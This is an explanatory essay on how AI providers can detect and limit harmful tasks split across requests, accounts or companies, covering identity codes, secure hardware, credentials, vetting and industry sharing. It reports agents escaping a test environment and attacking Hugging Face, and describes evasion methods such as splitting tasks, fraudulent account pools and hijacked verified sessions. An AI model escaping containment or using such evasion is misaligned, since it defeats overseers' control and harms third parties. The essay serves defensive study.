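Many people reach a model through another company's app, and the provider may see all of that app's users as one account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that the app's owner label each request with a "safety identifier", a code that stays the same for each user. The owner can make the code by hashing the user's email address, which means running it through a calculation that is hard to reverse. OpenAI sees the code, but only the app's owner knows whose it is. Anthropic accepts a similar code, and intermediaries such as Vercel pass these codes on to several AI companies (*AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*).

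These codes are already in use, and they improve detection by separating the histories of people who share an account. According to OpenRouter's *User tracking*, without them the AI company may see all of an app's users as one person and block the whole app because of one user's misuse.

However, the codes are only as reliable as the business that assigns them. OpenAI doesn't require them, and it lets apps send a temporary session code for people who haven't logged in. Those people's histories may therefore start over with each session. An attacker can open a second account with the app, and a dishonest reseller can invent a new code for every request.

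Hashing an email address does not make its owner anonymous. Anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match, unless the business mixes in a secret key. The requests themselves may also contain the user's name.

A mistaken block can be hard to undo. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company blocks an identifier after a "high confidence policy violation" and "cannot currently unblock" it. An app could restore a wrongly blocked user by assigning a new identifier, but an attacker could return the same way, so OpenAI asks apps to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

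### Checks inside secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The processor can also prove to outsiders which program is running inside, a process called attestation.

For the exam, the student's device would first check this proof and then encrypt her request so that only the approved program could read it. The program would compare the request with her ledger, which it keeps encrypted, and tell the tutor only whether to answer. Nobody at the university could read her history. The check loses no accuracy in principle, because the program can read everything, but people could no longer review its mistakes unless the design gave them access. The system would also have to prevent the university from restoring an old copy of the ledger, which would erase her latest entries.

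*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a way to stop such a program from turning into general surveillance. The monitoring company and the party it monitors both sign a plan that sets out what an open-source model may look for, and both must sign any change. *Auditor in a box* presents this as a relaxed form of zero data retention. Requiring the customer's signature protects customers from a provider that quietly widens its search, but the provider also can't look for a newly discovered danger until the customer agrees.

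OpenAI is moving towards checks that don't rely on routine human access. One example is the system that leaves the text on customers' own infrastructure. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali also argues that encryption, secure hardware and attestation can support strong safeguards.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says secure hardware is currently the only practical way to protect data while a model processes it. But *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) warns that existing systems of one common type can leak the model's responses. Attestation proves which program ran, but not that its judgements about people are fair.

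Cryptography can go further and hide requests from the provider entirely. *FuseFSS* (2026), which makes this more efficient, acknowledges that it could hinder abuse prevention and suggests limiting the number of requests and checking outputs where the system reveals them. If those checks examined each output separately, the proofs of A, B and C would all pass.

### Credentials that hide who is asking

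An anonymous credential lets a service limit how much each person uses it without learning who sent which request. Suppose the university gives each student 20 single-use tokens a week. The university signs each token without seeing the serial number, so it can later recognise its signature but can't tell which student received the token. A student uses one token per request, and the tutor stores the serial number so nobody can use that token again. The tutor still reads each request, but the tokens don't show which requests came from the same student.

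This hides the connection that a defence against splitting needs. The exam takes only three requests, so a quota low enough to stop it would also stop most revision.

A quota is more effective against repeated attempts. Suppose a task has six pieces and the service independently refuses each request with a probability of 20%. An attacker with six tokens has a 26% chance of getting all the pieces. With eight tokens the chance is 80%, and with twelve it is over 99%. The quota therefore has to be close to the number of pieces to make much difference, and few honest users could work within six requests.

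Cryptographers have also designed credentials that carry a hidden record of past use. In principle, the student's device could hold her ledger and prove, without revealing the ledger, that lemma C would not complete the set. The tutor would learn only whether the proof succeeded. This would preserve the ledger's protection and much of her privacy. It would require everything an ordinary ledger needs, plus a way to stop her from getting a second credential, which probably means checking her identity once.

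sysdesign-wiki's *TEE-for-private-AI-inference* describes a simpler use, which combines secure hardware with anonymous credentials. The service keeps no record between sessions so that a later break-in can't expose old conversations. Without those records, it can't check anyone's history.

### Matching records between companies

The student could also get A and B from the tutor and C from another company's chatbot. The two companies could look for shared users without exchanging their customer lists. Each company scrambles its users' email addresses with a secret key, then scrambles the other's scrambled list with its own key. The order in which the keys are applied makes no difference, so an address on both lists ends up as the same code, while the other addresses stay hidden. The companies could also use secure hardware. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026)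 cites a 2017 design that uses such hardware for private membership tests, which check whether an item is on someone else's list.

A match shows only that somebody uses both services, as many honest people do. More elaborate methods could combine the encrypted ledgers and reveal only the users who have all three lemmas. But an attacker could avoid a match by giving each company a different email address. The companies could match requests instead of email addresses, but exact matching fails if someone changes the wording, and the pieces of a split task are different anyway.

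Private matching is therefore only a proposal for split tasks. The cooperation described in Anthropic's report was more ordinary, such as OpenAI's tip about the influence campaign in Kenya.

### The intrusion that remains

A service could delete every request within seconds and keep only one yes-or-no entry for each piece of a protected task. To update the entries, it would still have to link today's request to last month's from the same person and work out what they amount to together.

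Linking a person's requests can reveal private facts that no single request does, just as it can reveal a split task. An employee might ask about the side effects of a fertility drug, a few weeks later about parental leave, and then about how to discuss a long absence with a manager. Together, these questions suggest that she is trying to have a child. Deleting the text afterwards limits what a thief or a court can obtain, but the service may already have drawn that conclusion and acted on it.

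Sun and colleagues note that stronger identity checks tie accounts more closely to the people behind them "at a cost in access and privacy". A service can limit the loss of privacy by checking for something specific. A program that checks only whether someone has lemmas A, B and C reveals much less about that person than a model that searches months of conversation for anything suspicious. But a service can run such a specific check only for tasks whose pieces it has already listed.

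## What can reduce the risk besides watching requests?

If a service can't tell from its log who combines the answers, it can look for evidence elsewhere or give people less to combine. Sun and colleagues list measures of both kinds, including payment, identity checks and restricted tools, and warn that they "impose access and evasion costs". These measures could also make up for what a proof gate lacks, because identity checks and vetting give better information about who receives an output, and controlled execution and checks on physical goods limit what the recipient can do with it.

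### Making new accounts expensive

If the AI tutor accepts only university logins, the exam student can't pose as three people. Her ledger will already contain A and B when she asks for C, so a proof about that ledger now applies to a real person. Three classmates can still get around the login requirement by sharing their notes.

Commercial services are moving part of the way towards this. OpenAI lets one identity document verify only one API organisation every 90 days, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026). Someone with only his own passport would need 450 days to verify six organisations for a six-piece task, but six friends with a passport each could start at once.

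Making accounts expensive adds little to the cost of a split task, because the attacker needs few of them. If each verified account cost $100, copying a model through 5,000 accounts would cost $500,000, but using one account for each of six pieces of a task would cost $600. Expensive accounts do more against attackers who learn by trial and error. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, an attacker who adjusted his approach according to which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed it. Attackers learn this way much more slowly if they lose accounts when attempts fail and can't replace them cheaply.

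Anthropic asks only some users for identification. *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask when someone uses certain capabilities or during routine checks. Anthropic also demands identification when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and bans accounts that fail verification. But the requests in a well-split task look harmless, so they may never trigger the check.

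Determined groups also get around account bans and identity checks. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Another group stockpiled verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and hijacked sessions in which victims had completed identity checks. A passport check shows that a real person presented a document, but somebody else may be sending the requests.

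Identity checks also burden honest users. Anthropic accepts only original, physical government photo IDs, which excludes people who have only a digital licence or a temporary paper document. Users may also have to supply a selfie and a template of their facial geometry, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic told reporters that the checks applied to a small subset of flagged users, who could use them to appeal. Anonymous credentials could hide users' names from the service afterwards, but somebody would still have to check the documents once.

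A valid document doesn't guarantee access either. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* describes users who say they lost their accounts after verifying with Russian passports. One said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available. These are the users' own reports, and the reason for the bans is unclear.

### Giving vetted people more

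Two people who send identical requests may have different jobs and answer to different people. Trusted-access programmes use this information to decide who gets sensitive help. The tutor could do the same by giving the lecturer all three lemmas while still using the ledger for students.

OpenAI began such a programme for cybersecurity alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes it as "identity and trust-based". The programme is now part of a larger one called Daybreak, which has two special tiers. In the Blue tier, several models refuse fewer requests from approved customers doing defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. The Red tier adds specialised models and covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. OpenAI requires separate approval and stronger verification for this tier.

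Applicants may have to describe their organisation and the work they want to do. OpenAI considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals can apply, but the last criterion probably favours an established security company over a student or an independent researcher.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology after investigating two researchers who used Claude to study venoms and toxins. Its classifier let most of the work through by design, because the same research could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic now considers trusted-user programmes "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biological help. But the people in its biology cases were working scientists, some at state-backed institutions, so confirming that they worked at real laboratories would not have been enough to decide whether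 to trust them. Someone has to decide which institutions to trust, and that decision is partly political.

Vetting can also admit attackers and turn away honest applicants. If 10,000 people apply, ten of them intending harm, and the reviewers reject 90% of those ten and 10% of everyone else, they admit one attacker and turn away 999 honest people. That attacker may now be more dangerous than before, since a model that refuses less might do the whole task without any splitting. There is little public evidence on the real error rates.

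### Withholding a capability from the public

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave only certain partners access to the model's most advanced cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold, meaning it can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight. At launch, even Daybreak customers could use it only for common defensive tasks, not to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). According to its help pages, OpenAI now offers Red customers a version of Astra that refuses less, while Blue customers get the model with its standard safeguards.

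A company can withhold an essential piece of a harmful task from everyone except people it trusts. This works even if the company can't tell which users share answers, but how well it works depends on how the company does it. If OpenAI keeps a specialised model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber off the public service, nobody can reach that model by rewording a request there. If the public model has the skill but refuses to use it, splitting the task may still work.

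Defenders lose useful help in the meantime. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's answer, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), is to get strong models to trusted defenders before attackers use AI at scale. A small hospital that can't spare anyone to apply for access is likely to get this protection late or not at all.

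Criminals also try to steal access to restricted models. One criminal group in Anthropic's report attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the group stole other companies' access keys.

### Keeping the results inside

A service can also do the sensitive work in an environment it controls and release only a limited result. A hospital might let researchers analyse its patient records there and take away only the averages. Similarly, an AI service could verify that a customer owns a website, search a copy of it for flaws, and return the repaired code without the exploits it used for testing.

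Keeping the exploit only inside the environment gives a proof gate more direct control over its use than the other measures do, because the gate can check each action against the current state, as it can with a power grid. This stops splitting as long as every order runs in that environment and the gate's rule covers the orders' combined effect.

The released results still reveal some information. A repair shows an expert roughly where the flaw was, and a series of individually harmless averages can expose one patient's data, just as two salary totals exposed Ann's pay. The environment must also prevent agents from escaping. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the incident the first verifiable loss of control of its kind.

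Customers who aren't allowed to send their code or data to an outside company can't use such a service, and others will find it slower or more expensive. It is also no use when the customer needs to read the answer, such as a student who wants to learn from a proof that stays on the university's computer.

### Checks on physical goods

Checks at a later, physical stage can reduce the risk without being conclusive. Companies that make DNA to order can check both what a customer wants and who the customer is. An order comes with a name, a delivery address and usually an institution that can confirm its purpose. The company doesn't need to know which chatbot or chatbots the customer used.

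Screening works best when every supplier does it, since a customer refused by one can try another, and this is the main argument for requiring it by law. Screening also delays honest orders, and it is most likely to cause difficulty for people without a well-known institution behind them, such as founders of new companies or scientists in countries that suppliers rarely deal with.

### What AI companies can tell one another

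Anthropic describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 fraudulent dating apps and divided the work among several companies' models. Claude held the conversations, another model suggested replies for paid workers to send, and a third produced profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and the fraud was not visible in any single exchange. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other AI companies what it had found.

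The main standing arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement the members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats including potential attackers, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, and the Forum has developed guidance and test data on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum reports concrete improvements at member companies but gives no figures.

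This helps companies recognise known methods and suspects. It doesn't pool users' histories, so it would not reveal that the exam student got A and B from the tutor and C elsewhere. Companies also cooperate on particular problems. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models.

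US competition law leaves room for most of this. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the two federal enforcement agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement referred to information such as attack signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or customers. Agreements about capabilities, release dates or deployment terms are more likely to raise concerns.

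A company achieves little by refusing to supply one piece of a split task if a rival supplies it. Anthropic saw researchers from the Chinese company Zhipu give up on copying Claude Fable's cyber skills and switch to an older Claude and another company's model, because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. A joint promise between companies to withhold a capability would prevent such switching, but it is legally riskier than sharing the evidence and letting each company decide for itself.

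The companies disagree about whether they need new legal protection. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies could work on safety without one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to stop competition law from deterring legitimate cooperation. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could shield the leading companies from competitors. Official guidance might be enough for technical sharing, but it would not prevent private lawsuits.

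Privacy law is a bigger obstacle to combining ledgers. Under the GDPR, a company needs a separate legal ground to pass personal data to another company. A description of an attack method contains little personal data, and a warning about one confirmed attacker is fairly easy to justify. Routinely exchanging every user's partial ledger would be much harder to justify, because nearly all users have done nothing wrong. Sharing also spreads mistakes, so a wrongly flagged virologist could lose access to several services at once.

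### The limit set by open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, with no account to verify and no history for a provider to inspect. Of the measures above, only the checks on physical goods still apply. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The estimate is for general ability, so the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

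Safeguards on a model still reduce risk when the model can do things that open models can't. Suppose an attacker can complete 30% of a set of harmful tasks with an open model alone, and 70% with help from a guarded model. Effective safeguards then prevent 40% of the tasks. If a new open model can complete 65% alone, the same safeguards prevent only 5%, while honest users face as many refusals as before. A company should therefore keep checking whether the help its model withholds has become freely available.

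Anthropic's bird flu case shows how strong safeguards on the most capable models can help while less protected models remain less capable. Anthropic's classifiers blocked high-risk biology on its stronger models, so the researcher worked with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were less capable and had weaker safeguards. Anthropic estimated that these models gave him mostly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model could have.

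Mass copying may shorten the lead. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign between May and July 2026, and says Alibaba used such exchanges to train its Qwen models. In its own research, Anthropic also found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities even from exchanges that hardly mention them, without inheriting the original model's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. Still, copying on that scale takes thousands of accounts, so identity checks are useful against it as well as against individual split tasks.

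The value of a four-month lead depends on what defenders can do in that time. A software company with early access to a strong model can find and fix many of the flaws in its software. Four months is rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine, so checks on physical materials matter more in biology.
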